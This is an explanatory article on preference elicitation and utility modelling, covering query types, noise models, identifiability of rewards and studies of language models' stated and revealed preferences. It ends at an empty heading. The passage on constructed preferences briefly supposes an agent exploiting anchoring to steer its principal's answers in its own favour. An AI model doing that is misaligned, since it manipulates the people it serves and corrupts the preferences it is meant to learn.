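# Modelling a utility function that can only be queried

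## An agent that can only ask what another agent wants

Preference elicitation means asking someone questions in order to make a good decision on their behalf. The principal is the person, organisation or machine whose preferences the decision should serve, and the agent asks the questions and then chooses. A financial adviser with a new client is an agent, and so is a program that books travel. Neither can look up what the principal wants, so they have to ask, and every question takes someone's time or money.

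Much of the theory comes from electronic commerce. In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (2003), Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm gave the example of a shopping agent, a program that must know a user's preferences before it can act correctly for her. They also considered combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on bundles because two items together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. Here the auctioneer is the agent and every bidder is a principal. Answering questions in such auctions takes a lot of work. Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues report in *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) that a large auction of radio spectrum can run to more than 100 rounds, each requiring bidders to do a good deal of business modelling.

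The agent therefore has a reason to stop asking as soon as it can decide well. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, compared elicitation with the part of learning theory in which a learner asks questions to identify an unknown function. Elicitation has a narrower aim. In an auction, the aim is to find the best division of the goods, and the agent can often do this while large parts of each bidder's function remain unknown. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the choice of what to ask a single user next as a decision problem in its own right, because some facts about her preferences affect the quality of the final choice much more than others. The agent has to weigh that quality against the effort and time that questions take.

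### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a comparison: the principal ranks one option above another, or is indifferent between them. A preference ordering ranks a whole set of options in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the two conditions that make such a ranking possible. Under completeness, the principal can compare any two options in the set. Under transitivity, if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both hold and the set is finite, there is always a way to attach a number u to each option so that

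u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when B is at least as good as A.

A function u with this property is a utility function for the principal. Its values only have to reproduce the ranking, not measure pleasure or money.

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. If the principal's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the continuity and independence axioms, then there is a utility function such that the principal always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). This function is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them, and independence requires that mixing two lotteries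 with the same third one leaves their order unchanged.

Real principals may not meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, expresses doubt that anyone should have to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Work on elicitation usually sets such doubts aside. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which describes how to learn a decision maker's utility from paired choices, begins by assuming that a unique true utility function exists and that there are no errors in the answers or in the agent's reading of them. The true utility function is the hidden function that scores outcomes by the principal's own preferences. Assuming that it exists is an idealisation, and assuming the absence of error is a bolder one when the principal is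 human.

### Kinds of question

A query is one question to the principal and its answer. Five kinds recur in the literature, and three holiday destinations are enough to illustrate them.

| Kind of query | Example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How much is a week in Bangkok worth to you? | A number |
| Comparison | Would you rather go to Bangkok or to Cardiff? | One of the two |
| Standard gamble | Would you take Bangkok for certain, or a ticket with a 3 in 4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam? | The sure outcome or the ticket |
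| Demand | At these prices for flights, hotels and tours, what would you buy? | A bundle |
| Choice from a list | Which of these six holidays would you book? | One item |

The value query is the most direct, since its answer is the utility itself, or the value in money. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) calls value queries cognitively complex and typically impractical in real auctions, where demand queries are the usual form. In a demand query, the auctioneer announces a price for every item, and the bidder names the bundle x that maximises v(x) − p·x, her value for the bundle minus its total price. Formally, this is a search through every possible bundle, but it is similar to what people do when they shop.

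Demand queries are convenient for bidders but can limit an auction's efficiency, which Soumalias and colleagues measure as the share of the best achievable total value that the final allocation secures. They prove that in some auctions demand queries alone, even infinitely many of them, cannot raise efficiency more than slightly above 50%. With enough value queries, the auctioneer can always reach 100%. Their own design starts with demand queries, which are more useful while the auctioneer knows almost nothing, and then switches to value queries.

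Comparison queries require much less information. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes them as the most widely used form, because they are easy to put to a decision maker. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a query consists of a context and two candidate responses. The voter returns 1 if the first has the higher utility and 0 if the second does, so each answer carries at most one bit. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used comparison queries with language models. In each prompt, the experimenters described two possible states of the world and asked for only the letter of the preferred one. Because answers can shift with framing, they posed each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

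In a standard gamble, the principal chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery over two prizes. The probability at which the principal becomes indifferent places the sure outcome on a numerical scale between the prizes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent might show its user a list of paired bets, one safer and one riskier, in which the riskier bet grows more attractive from line to line, and note where the user switches. A traveller's switch would show when she will risk a delay or a missed flight for the chance of a shorter journey. Although the bets are laid out as a list, the user compares only two at a time, whereas in a choice from a list (the last row of the table) the principal sees all the options together and picks a favourite.

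### The principal as a black box

An observer can choose a black box's inputs and see its outputs but cannot inspect its workings. In the post *Learning human preferences* (2020), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to a system. Black-box access gives the system's input–output behaviour. White-box access gives the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. A reader of the post compared the three levels to a binary that one can only run, source code in which random strings have replaced all the names, and the same source code with well-chosen names.

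Preference elicitation assumes only part of the lowest of these levels, black-box access. With full black-box access, the agent could in principle obtain the answer to every possible question. Armstrong calls access "partial" when it covers some but not all of a system's behaviour, and an agent that incurs a penalty for each query has partial access in this sense. It has to infer the answers to the questions it has not asked.

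Armstrong stresses that many different white boxes fit the same black box. One can always add idle machinery to a model without changing its outputs, and quantum mechanics has two very different but equivalent formulations. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for elicitation, because the agent needs the right scores, not a correct account of how the principal arrives at them. A second ambiguity is more troublesome. Even a complete algorithm can be labelled in several ways, and observation alone is not enough to determine which part of it counts as "preferences", so someone has to assume an answer. Query-based methods do so at the outset, when they treat the reply to "which do you prefer?" as a report of preference rather than of a passing mood or a wish to please.

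### What the agent can keep

Once the answers start to arrive, the agent can store what it learns in three ways.

The simplest model is a record of past answers, which the agent consults when the same question comes up again. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how artificial agents predict one another, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe a more capable version that also stores a measure of similarity between cases and predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar old ones. The predictions depend on this measure, which somebody has to specify or learn. Storage is also a difficulty, because n attributes with m possible values each give up to mⁿ distinct cases.

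The agent can also acquire a habit, a learned rule that leads from a situation straight to an action of the kind the principal has approved before. An approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects the principal to rate most highly, is an example. A habit is quick to apply and does not require a theory of why the principal approved, but it is less useful in unfamiliar situations. In discussing models of other agents' behaviour, Albrecht and Stone note that it is difficult to generalise from observed actions when the preferences behind them are unknown. An assistant that has only learned to book the nine o'clock train cannot choose a replacement when that train no longer runs. It could rank the alternatives if it had learned that its principal wants to arrive before noon and hates changing trains.

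To rank the alternatives, the agent needs a surrogate, an explicit model of the true utility function. The model is explicit because it scores options the agent has never asked about and is separate from the procedure that chooses, so a planner can use it to search for the best option. Albrecht and Stone list two advantages of keeping models separate from planning: different planning algorithms can use the same model, and people can inspect it. Implicit models, which build what the agent has learned about the other party into the planning itself, may gain something from the merger but lack both advantages. A surrogate can be a single function or, as in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, a set of functions that remain plausible after the answers so far. The boundaries are not sharp, since a record with a very good measure of similarity starts to behave like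 a surrogate.

### A million plans

As a running example, suppose an agent has to choose a plan for its principal, and 20 yes/no features describe each plan. For a trip, the features might include whether there is a hire car, whether there is an airport transfer, and whether the hotel is in the centre. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no turns each plan into a string x = (x₁, …, x₂₀), and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such strings. The principal can score any plan on request, and each request is a value query, but she cannot write down the rule behind her scores. At a minute per answer, scoring every plan would take her about two years, working continuously.

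The plainest surrogate for this problem adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

û(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

Here û is the agent's estimate of u, and it uses 21 numbers in place of more than a million. Suppose the principal gives the bare plan 40 points, the same plan with an airport transfer 45, and the same plan with a hire car 47. The surrogate adds 5 points for the transfer and 7 for the car, so it predicts 52 for a plan with both. She might well give that plan 46, because a transfer is a waste of money when a car is waiting at the airport. The agent never asked about any plan with both features, so its data can't reveal the mistake.

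An agent that can ask the principal directly might still use a surrogate to reduce the number of questions it needs. If each answer gives information about many plans, the agent may find a very good plan after dozens of queries instead of thousands, provided that the principal's preferences roughly fit the surrogate's assumptions.

The surrogate is also quicker to evaluate. A laptop can compute û for all 1,048,576 plans in about a second, and a planner can score the same plans repeatedly without asking the other agent any more questions. This advantage is separate from the first, since it would matter even if fitting the surrogate took many questions.

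The remaining reason to keep a surrogate is that the agent can reuse it. Suppose a strike the day before departure rules out every plan that includes a flight. An agent that kept only the name of the best plan has to start asking again, but an agent with a surrogate can remove those plans and repeat its search without asking anything new. This is sound as long as the strike has not also changed what the principal wants from the trip.

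## What the answers reveal about a utility function

The additive surrogate for travel plans contains 21 numbers, which the agent has to set from the principal's answers. How precisely it can set them depends on the kind of question. Some answers place an option on a numerical scale, while others only rank it, and many utility functions give the same ranking but lead to different choices of plan when outcomes are uncertain.

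### The standard gamble

Suppose that the traveller likes Cardiff best of the three destinations and Amsterdam least. Expected utility theory leaves the zero and the unit of her utility function open, so the agent can set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0 without assuming anything about her. It then offers her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that leads to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility of the ticket is

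p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If she is indifferent at probability p, Bangkok and the ticket are worth the same to her, so u(Bangkok) = p. The agent can measure the utility of any other outcome between the best and the worst in the same way, and all the utilities are on one scale.

Few people can name their point of indifference on request, but most can say which of two options they would take. The agent therefore estimates p by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It begins with a ticket at p = 1/2. If she keeps Bangkok, its utility is at least 1/2 and the next ticket has p = 3/4; if she takes the ticket, the next one has p = 1/4. Suppose the true utility is 0.7. She keeps Bangkok at 1/2, takes the ticket at 3/4, keeps Bangkok at 5/8 and 11/16, takes the ticket at 23/32 and 45/64, and keeps Bangkok at 89/128. After these seven answers, the agent knows that u(Bangkok) lies between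 89/128 and 90/128, an interval of width 1/128. In general, n answers leave an interval of width 1/2ⁿ.

The method is fragile if she makes mistakes. If she had taken the first ticket by accident, the agent would have searched the lower half of the scale and ended just below 1/2. The only sign of the mistake would have been that she kept Bangkok six times in a row.

The derivation also assumes that she weighs outcomes by the stated probabilities, but people often don't. They tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10 for certain and a 60% chance of $20. If u($0) = 0 and u($20) = 1, then u($10) = 0.6, so the first ten dollars seem to be worth more to her than the second ten. But a person who values every dollar equally would give the same answer if she treated 60% as 50%. One remedy is to use the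 same probabilities in every lottery and vary only the prizes. If her weighting depends only on the probabilities, it is then the same on both sides of each choice and cancels out.

### Comparisons without error

Now suppose the agent can ask only about sure outcomes and every answer is correct. If f is a strictly increasing function, then f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so a principal with the utility function f(u) answers every comparison the same way as a principal with u. Further questions can complete the ranking of outcomes, but they can't reveal anything else about u.

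A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between plans whose outcomes are certain, but not when a plan can go wrong. Suppose plan A has a certain utility of 50, while plan B has a utility of 90 or 20 with equal chances, depending on the weather. Plan B is better, with an expected utility of 55. If plan A's utility were 80 instead, the three outcomes would still be in the same order, and every question comparing them would get the same answer, but plan A would be better by 25.

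A value query would settle the matter if the number had the right meaning. When a principal gives a plan 50 points out of 100, she may only mean that it is middling. The agent can use the 50 in an expected-utility calculation only if she would also be indifferent between that plan and a coin toss between a plan with 100 points and a plan with none. Money has a clearer meaning, which is an advantage of demand queries. If a bidder picks bundle x at prices p, then for every other bundle y

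v(x) − v(y) ≥ p·x − p·y,

so a single answer puts a bound, in money, on the difference between x and each of its rivals. A choice from a list gives less. Picking one holiday out of six amounts to five comparisons, and leaves the order of the other five open.

If we assume a form for the utility function, we can learn something from comparisons about the sizes of utilities. For example, if the utility of a plan is the sum of its features' contributions, and the principal would rather have a hire car than an airport transfer and a sea view together, then the car contributes more than the other two combined. With a million plans to compare, such inequalities can confine the contributions to a narrow range, though their common unit remains undetermined. This precision depends on additivity, which fails for the traveller who has no use for a transfer when she already has a car.

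### Choices with noise

Ask a person the same question twice and she may answer differently. This looks like a pure loss, but how often she contradicts herself carries information that perfect answers lack. The usual model is logistic, and for paired comparisons it goes by the name of Bradley–Terry:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

Here β is the precision of her choices. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option. Solving for the difference in utility gives

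β(u(x) − u(y)) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If the traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok 75% of the time and Cardiff over Amsterdam 99% of the time, the two utility gaps are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 99 = 4.60. On the scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is therefore 1 − 1.10/4.60 = 0.76, calculated without asking the traveller about lotteries.

The model leaves the zero point and the scale of the utilities undetermined. A constant added to every utility cancels in the subtraction, and doubling every utility while halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to set both by convention. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, set the zero point by making the scores sum to zero. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large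 Language Models*, set the scale by making the sizes of the main preference weights sum to one, because a principal's caring more has the same effect on the data as choosing more precisely.

In Thurstone's model the noise sits in the utilities themselves. Each time the question comes up, the utility of option x takes a fresh value from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the principal picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the draws are independent,

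P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Again one can add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, without changing a single probability.

Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for logistic noise and unlimited data, and warn that it depends on the exact form of the noise. For the traveller's 75% and 99%, Thurstone's model with equal variances gives Bangkok a utility of 0.71, while the logistic model gives 0.76. If someone prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the logistic model predicts that she will choose A over C 90% of the time and Thurstone's predicts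 91%, so telling the models apart would take thousands of repetitions. If she makes the same choice every time, we can infer from either model only that the gap in utility is large compared with the noise.

### Watching instead of asking

An agent can also infer preferences without asking questions, by observing what the principal does anyway. Inverse reinforcement learning does this for behaviour that unfolds over many steps. It infers a reward function, which scores each step. The principal's utility for a whole course of events is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step. Observation takes no extra time from the principal, and the observed choices have real stakes. But the agent can't choose the situations, and it needs a theory of how the principal plans.

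Skalse and colleagues asked which reward functions remain possible when such data are unlimited and the theory of planning is correct. They treat two reward functions as equivalent for a data source if both would generate exactly the same data. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. If all the equivalent functions recommend the same action, the agent doesn't need to know which one is true.

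One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s (Φ here is unrelated to the normal distribution) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. What is added on arriving at a state is cancelled on leaving it, so over a whole journey from s₀ only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every journey from s₀, so shaping never changes which of them is best.

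A more troublesome ambiguity arises when a step has an uncertain result. Suppose a standby ticket gets the traveller home tonight or tomorrow, with equal chances. Rewards of 10 for tonight and 2 for tomorrow average 6, as do rewards of 6 for each, so we can't infer from her willingness to buy standby tickets which pair is correct.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in one environment | Every change that leaves the same actions optimal |
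| Behaviour with logistic errors | Shaping, and how reward divides among the possible results of a step |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | The unit at least; in some environments, any rescaling that keeps the order and the zero |
| Comparisons of such stretches with logistic errors of known precision | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete courses of events | The unit, shaping that is equal at every starting point, and the rewards of unreachable steps |

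Most of this ambiguity is harmless for an agent that will act in the environment where it collected the data, except when the data are error-free comparisons, as plans A and B illustrated. In a new environment, the ambiguity is no longer guaranteed to be harmless. If the airline changes its schedule so that standby passengers get home the same night nine times out of ten, the ticket is worth 9.2 under the first pair of rewards but still 6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a source of data leaves this kind of ambiguity and the probabilities of a step change, the learned rewards for that step can average to any number. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where a step leads, as they do for travellers. An agent that wants to reuse its surrogate after a strike or a change of timetable therefore has a reason to ask about the outcomes themselves.

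### Separating preferences from biases

Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the person gets from preferences to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it contains all her rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with her observed policy π if p(R) = π.

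Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since one can always pair it with a planner that ignores its input and puts out π. Observation alone therefore rules out no reward function, even when the agent can predict her every action perfectly. Three compatible pairs are degenerate:

- An indifferent planner, which puts out π whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
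- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function.

Suppose a traveller always buys the flexible ticket and never changes her booking. At least five explanations predict the same purchases. She may value peace of mind, or she may overestimate the chance that her plans will change. The other three explanations are degenerate: she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, she values buying flexible tickets for its own sake, or she detests flexible tickets and always chooses what she detests.

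Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't rule out the odd readings. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair yields π by one short operation, applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair is easy to build from π, so it can't be much more complex than π and is therefore among the simplest compatible pairs. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible pair (p, R) from its opposite (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce π, and they are about equally complex.

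This is proven, provided the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. It is a conjecture, supported by arguments, that the pair people would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, for instance that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements that differ between people. In the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence axiom, subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

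In the comments on *Learning human preferences*, a reader objected that a separate module for preferences shortens the description. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, an observer who has noted what each team wants needs to update only one fact. Armstrong answered that such a module looks simple to humans because they already have a theory of mind, and that only experiments could show whether it is simple for other reasoners. The objection has some force for programs that share much of their structure with human thought. It doesn't apply to the negated pair, because that pair has the same modules as the sensible one.

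Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which it can't derive from observation. Armstrong's post suggests a few, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Asking questions does not remove the need for these assumptions, since an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always names the option she likes least is another example of the anti-greedy planner. But unlike a purchase, a question comes with a convention, known to both parties, about what a sincere reply means.

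### Whether there is a function to find

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people have a true utility function to locate. In an online exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, he wrote that he didn't think any map from states of affairs to degrees of liking represented his behaviour well. Questions could reveal a lot about his preferences, including things he would consider bad even if he liked them at the time, but he thought the answers would not define a utility function. He offered some simple alternatives. A person might consist of interacting processes that want different things. What she wants might change over time or depend on the options in front of her. Or she might have conflicting preferences about her own preferences, and settle them differently depending on how her reflection proceeds.

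Kosoy replied that a utility function has to be a good standard for what people should do, whether or not it describes what they do. People who notice a bias in themselves usually conclude that they acted stupidly, not that they have no idea what they want, and Kosoy took this as evidence of an underlying standard. She also asked readers to imagine a cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. She argued that after generations of study, human researchers would surely understand what the aliens valued, much as physicists have come to understand nature, and that a program could in principle do the same.

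When Christiano then asked about a committee, Kosoy answered that if its members cooperate so well that none could gain without another losing, the committee acts as though it maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, and an observer can recover that sum from its decisions. Christiano objected that real committees have not reached such a compromise, so assuming that they have leaves out the hard part. Kosoy proposed treating poor decisions as those of a reasoner who is short of time. Someone might choose a homeopathic pill in a hurry but a conventional one after working through the evidence, and giving more weight to the considered choice would show that she wants to get well.

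The two views are closer than they sound. Christiano would also rely on deliberation, by predicting what people would conclude if they reflected long enough. They disagree about whether an observer can recover the result of reflection from ordinary behaviour, without specifying how the reflection should go. Kosoy's argument from bias seems too weak to settle this. A person who admits that some of her choices were mistakes has a standard for judging those choices, but this does not mean that one function scores everything she might choose.

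A related objection from psychology is that people may construct their preferences while they answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a survey in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. Ariely and his co-authors called such preferences "arbitrarily coherent" because the starting point is arbitrary but later answers are consistent with it. A set of answers can therefore pass every test of consistency and closely fit a utility function that did not exist before the interview. A better check is to interview the same person, or similar people, from different starting points and see whether the fitted functions agree. An agent that chooses its own questions could also exploit the effect to steer the answers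 in its favour.

### Language models as respondents

Language models are convenient subjects for such tests because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier question serves as an anchor. In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known attempt, researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models about pairs of these outcomes, usually sampling each prompt ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often and fitted Thurstone's model. They then repeatedly added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions, refitting the model each time. This gave a more accurate fit than choosing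 the same number of pairs at random.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately, and the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. But low rates are easier to reach when the outcomes are far apart, such as a kayak and an asteroid. A stricter test used lotteries to check whether the fitted utilities also worked as expected utilities, which was not guaranteed because they came from the noise in the choices. In larger models, the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the average of the fitted utilities of its prizes.

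The fitted functions also had implications that the models did not state. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly. The fit can't show whether the trade or the denial reflects the model's preference, and attributing the denial to bias or politeness would be a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

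Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps. They then had models choose between each step and 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should choose a higher step at least as often as a lower one, so the curve of its choices up a ladder should never fall. For the standard version of GPT-5.4, only 41.3% of the curves met this criterion, or 58.6% when the model reasoned before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both times, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not increase with size in this comparison. The criterion is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure. Another language model judged which ladders were sound, so the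 test partly measures whether models agree on what makes an outcome better.

Other criticism concerns wording and order. *Utility Engineering* reported that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages and several phrasings. Later results are less reassuring:

- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt switches individual preferences on or off. When the prompt asked which of two names the model would put first, it overwhelmingly gave the one that comes first in the alphabet.
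- *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in a second language. The models' profiles of choices moved by about 0.20 on average, and between two and six choices flipped.
- *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for features such as a view. Swapping the two options still affected every model's choices, and the smaller models' answers were too erratic for a logistic model to fit at all.

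The usual defence against order effects is to ask in both orders and average the answers. A model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent between the two options. *Utility Engineering* argues that this is the correct reading, because the averaged answers fit the model's other choices much better. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* points out that an average near one half could come from either a balanced preference or a fixed habit of picking one position. The difference matters for a surrogate because a respondent that picks by position may still have a preference that a better question would reveal.

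Chawla and colleagues held wording and order fixed and still found inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. They tested a condition that holds for any utility model with a single score per item and identically distributed noise: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The answers violated this condition more than chance would allow. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A stable cycle like this also refutes the model in *Utility Engineering*, because no set of means can produce one. Violations without a cycle don't refute that model, because it lets the variance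 differ between outcomes and so can break the condition itself.

In many cases a mixture of several consistent rankings predicted the answers better than a single ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to predict the answers on the moral dilemmas, but the jokes required about three. So Christiano's picture of a person as several processes with different preferences seems to fit some models on some subjects, while a single function is adequate on others. An agent that averaged the rankings would get a surrogate that matches none of them.

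Abels and colleagues (October 2026) tried to estimate preferences and decision errors together. Three language models played short games in which a player's own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. The utility function, up to a fixed unit, was

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE,

where X is the player's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental result. The weight θₐ measures altruism, θₑ dislike of inequality and θᵥ concern for the environment. Five more parameters described how the model decides: its precision, how steeply it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random. The researchers also gave each model 15 questionnaires and choice tasks: ten established ones of the kind that economists use to measure such preferences in people, and five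 of their own design.

According to the questionnaires, all three models valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own and cared a good deal about the environment, but in the games their altruism was close to zero and their concern for the environment was much lower. Poor planning can't fully explain this gap, because it remained in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. Estimates from one game usually carried over to another. Without refitting, they generally predicted choices at least as accurately as a benchmark that assumed the model perfectly pursued the preferences the researchers had instructed it to have.

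Each game had only one description, so differences in wording may account for part of the gap. But an agent that had built its surrogate from the questionnaires would have misjudged how these models act when something is at stake for them. The joint model is also subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A low contribution to a common fund can come from selfishness or from short-sighted planning, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique way to separate the two. It can carry that uncertainty into the estimated preferences, whereas a method that assumed perfect planning would attribute the low contribution entirely to selfishness.

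## How many questions it takes to find a good option

The number of questions an agent needs depends mostly on what it can assume about the true utility function before asking any. The trip with 20 yes/no features illustrates how much this number can vary. To keep the counting simple, suppose that the traveller answers every value query exactly and that her scores are utilities.

### Counting the unknowns

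If the agent assumes nothing, it can't infer her score for one plan from her scores for others. The last plan could still be the best after 1,048,575 answers, so in the worst case the agent has to ask about all 1,048,576. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes an extreme case, a function that is 1 for a single option and 0 for the rest. The best method is to try options at random without repeating any, which takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average for N options, or about 524,000 here.

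An additive function has only 21 unknowns, w₀ to w₂₀. The bare plan scores w₀ and the plan with feature i alone scores w₀ + wᵢ, so 21 queries are enough to determine them all. Fewer queries are not enough, because each answer gives one linear equation and 20 equations cannot determine 21 unknowns.

If features can also interact in pairs, the function becomes

u(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum has one term for each of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. That makes 211 unknowns, and the agent needs one further query per pair, about the plan that has just those two features. The interaction is that plan's score, minus the scores of the two single-feature plans, plus the score of the bare plan. For the traveller's hire car and airport transfer it is 46 − 47 − 45 + 40 = −6. Larger groups of interacting features add to the count in the same way.

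| Largest group that interacts | Unknowns | Time at a minute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 1 + 20 = 21 | 21 minutes |
| 2 features | 21 + 190 = 211 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 features | 211 + 1,140 = 1,351 | 22.5 hours |
| 4 features | 1,351 + 4,845 = 6,196 | 4.3 days |
| All 20 (any function) | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

*Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi, 2005) shows that communication stays polynomial in the number of items as long as the size of the interacting groups is fixed. If the group size grows with the number of items, value queries alone can't keep communication polynomial.

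Zinkevich and colleagues study another kind of structure, in which the function combines items in a tree and each item appears once. A SUM node adds up its branches, a MAX node counts only the best of them (she needs only one hotel), and an ALL node gives nothing unless every branch contributes (a flight is no use without a room). If the tree has only SUM and MAX nodes, the agent can rebuild it by asking about every single item and every pair, which takes 210 queries for 20 items. Two items meet at a SUM node if the pair is worth the sum of their values, and at a MAX node if it is worth only the larger value. With ALL nodes as well, the number of queries still grows at most in proportion to n².

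An agent can make such savings without building a model. It can start from any plan and change one feature at a time, keeping whichever version scores higher. If the function is additive, the agent finds the best plan in 21 queries without estimating any weights. Doerr notes that this works for any function in which each feature has a better setting regardless of the others. Suppose that each feature set the way the traveller prefers adds 10 points, and that each plan's score also includes its own adjustment of up to 4 points in either direction. Correcting a feature then always gains at least 2 points, so 21 queries still find the best plan. A complete surrogate would require querying all 1,048,576 plans, because no plan's adjustment can be inferred from the others.

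### The no-free-lunch theorem

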